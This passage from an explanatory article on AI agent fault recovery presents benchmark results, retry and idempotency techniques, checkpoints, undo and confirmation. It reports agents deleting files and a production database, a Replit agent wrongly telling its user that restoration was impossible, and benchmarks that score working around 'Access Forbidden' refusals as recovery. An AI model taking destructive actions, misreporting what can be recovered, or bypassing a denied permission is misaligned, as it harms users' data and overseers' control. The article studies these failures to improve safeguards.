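| Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

The warning made these models about four to six times as successful on tasks with implicit faults. They could therefore detect many of the faults but often didn't without being warned. The benefit was much smaller for some of the other models. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro with the warning completed fewer than half of the tasks with implicit faults.

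*Retrying* is the easiest remedy to automate. Mazumder and Lia added several remedies to Llama 3.3 70B, their weakest agent, and replayed the same faults. One repeated failed calls automatically, and another checked the format of each response. These are some of the numbers of scenarios passed, out of 10:

| Fault | No remedy | Retry | Format check | All remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
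| Permission denied | 3 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Outdated data | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Empty result without an error | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Retries didn't help with outdated data because no error message triggered them. Mazumder and Lia suggest checking timestamps for this fault but haven't tested that remedy. Differences of one or two scenarios mean little, since the results for the agent without remedies differed by up to three scenarios between two rounds of testing.

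The perfect scores for retries are also partly due to the experiment's design. AgentCheck changes only one response, so a repeated call gets the normal one. That is realistic for a brief timeout, but a service that denies permission will usually deny it again.

A retry can also do harm if the original call worked and only the reply was lost. Suppose a flight-booking service times out on 2% of calls and has already made the booking in half of those cases. An agent that always retries would then book twice on 1% of its tasks.

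Programmers can keep retries from duplicating an action by making calls *idempotent*, which means that repeating a call has no further effect. "Set the number of seats to two" is idempotent, while "add two seats" is not. For a booking, the agent can attach a unique number to the request and reuse it when it retries. If the service has already processed a request with that number, it returns the existing booking instead of making another. If the service doesn't support this, the agent should check whether the booking exists before it tries again.

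### Checkpoints, undo and confirmation

A *checkpoint* is a saved state that a user or program can restore later. Several programmers in the forum discussion on frontpage make checkpoints in Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, before they let an agent change anything. One describes a run in which Claude deleted a whole source file by mistake, noticed the error and tried to reverse it. The programmer thought Claude chose the wrong undo command, but it worked because the instructions required the agent to save a version after every command.

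Another participant points out that an agent can delete the folder where Git stores its versions as easily as any other folder. A checkpoint is therefore safer where the agent can't change it. The Gemini user could have easily recovered the lost files from a copy of the folder on another machine, whatever had happened to the originals.

*Undo* needs similar preparation. Vanlightly recommends techniques that databases already use, such as recording each operation before performing it, or adding new versions of data without overwriting the old ones. Vanlightly also doubts that an agent should make its own repairs once its picture of the world is wrong. The Gemini agent, for example, tried to recover files from a folder that had never existed.

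An agent may also mistake a recoverable state for an unrecoverable one. Days before the Gemini incident, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the company SaaStr, reported that an agent from the coding service Replit had deleted his production database. The agent told him that restoring it was impossible, but he tried anyway and got his data back.

Some actions, such as sending an email that someone then reads, can't be undone. *Confirmation* means asking a person before taking such an action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users specify which actions need their permission, but some programmers let it make more decisions alone to save time, according to Fortune (2026). Asking only before irreversible actions reduces interruptions, as the rule for the simulated lunar rover did.

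That rule depends on recognising which actions are irreversible. It might not have helped the Gemini user, because creating a folder and moving files into it both look easy to reverse. The moves were destructive only because the folder was missing. Confirmation therefore works better with read-back checks, which can show that an ordinary action is about to have an unusual effect.

The five benchmarks score the agent's answers and actions, not how much checkpoints, undo or confirmation reduce losses. These safeguards mainly limit the harm from a mistake the agent has already made or is about to make. A useful test would need to count lost files, duplicate payments and other lasting damage, as well as completed tasks.

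### Recovery that goes too far

An agent can also be too persistent. Suppose robot r1 reaches the main gate of loc2 and can't get in. Driving round to the side gate is a sensible recovery if the main gate is jammed, but it breaks a rule if the harbour master has closed loc2 to robots. A planner whose model records only that the main gate is impassable will choose the side gate in both cases, because the model has no variable for permission.

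Benchmarks that reward recovery can encourage agents to work around a restriction when they should stop. ToolMaze's permanent errors include "Tool Not Found", "Access Forbidden", "Account Suspended" and "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". If a task offers a substitute tool, switching to it after any of these errors is scored as a recovery. Switching may be fine when one of two public weather services refuses a request, but not when the refusal is meant to stop the agent from getting the information at all.

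AgentCheck applies the opposite standard to a denied permission. To pass, the agent must report the refusal and not try to get around it, even if a workaround would complete the user's request. In one scenario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro received a "Forbidden" error when it tried to create a file. It inspected the folder and read the accompanying notes, then reported that it lacked the required administrator permission.

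The software around the model can enforce part of this distinction by retrying timeouts automatically, passing every refusal to a person, and blocking other tools that would have the same effect as the forbidden action. Error messages aren't always clear enough for this, because "Access Forbidden" may mean that a login has expired or that someone has deliberately denied access. If the agent can't tell which, asking usually causes only a delay, while a workaround may do something irreversible.
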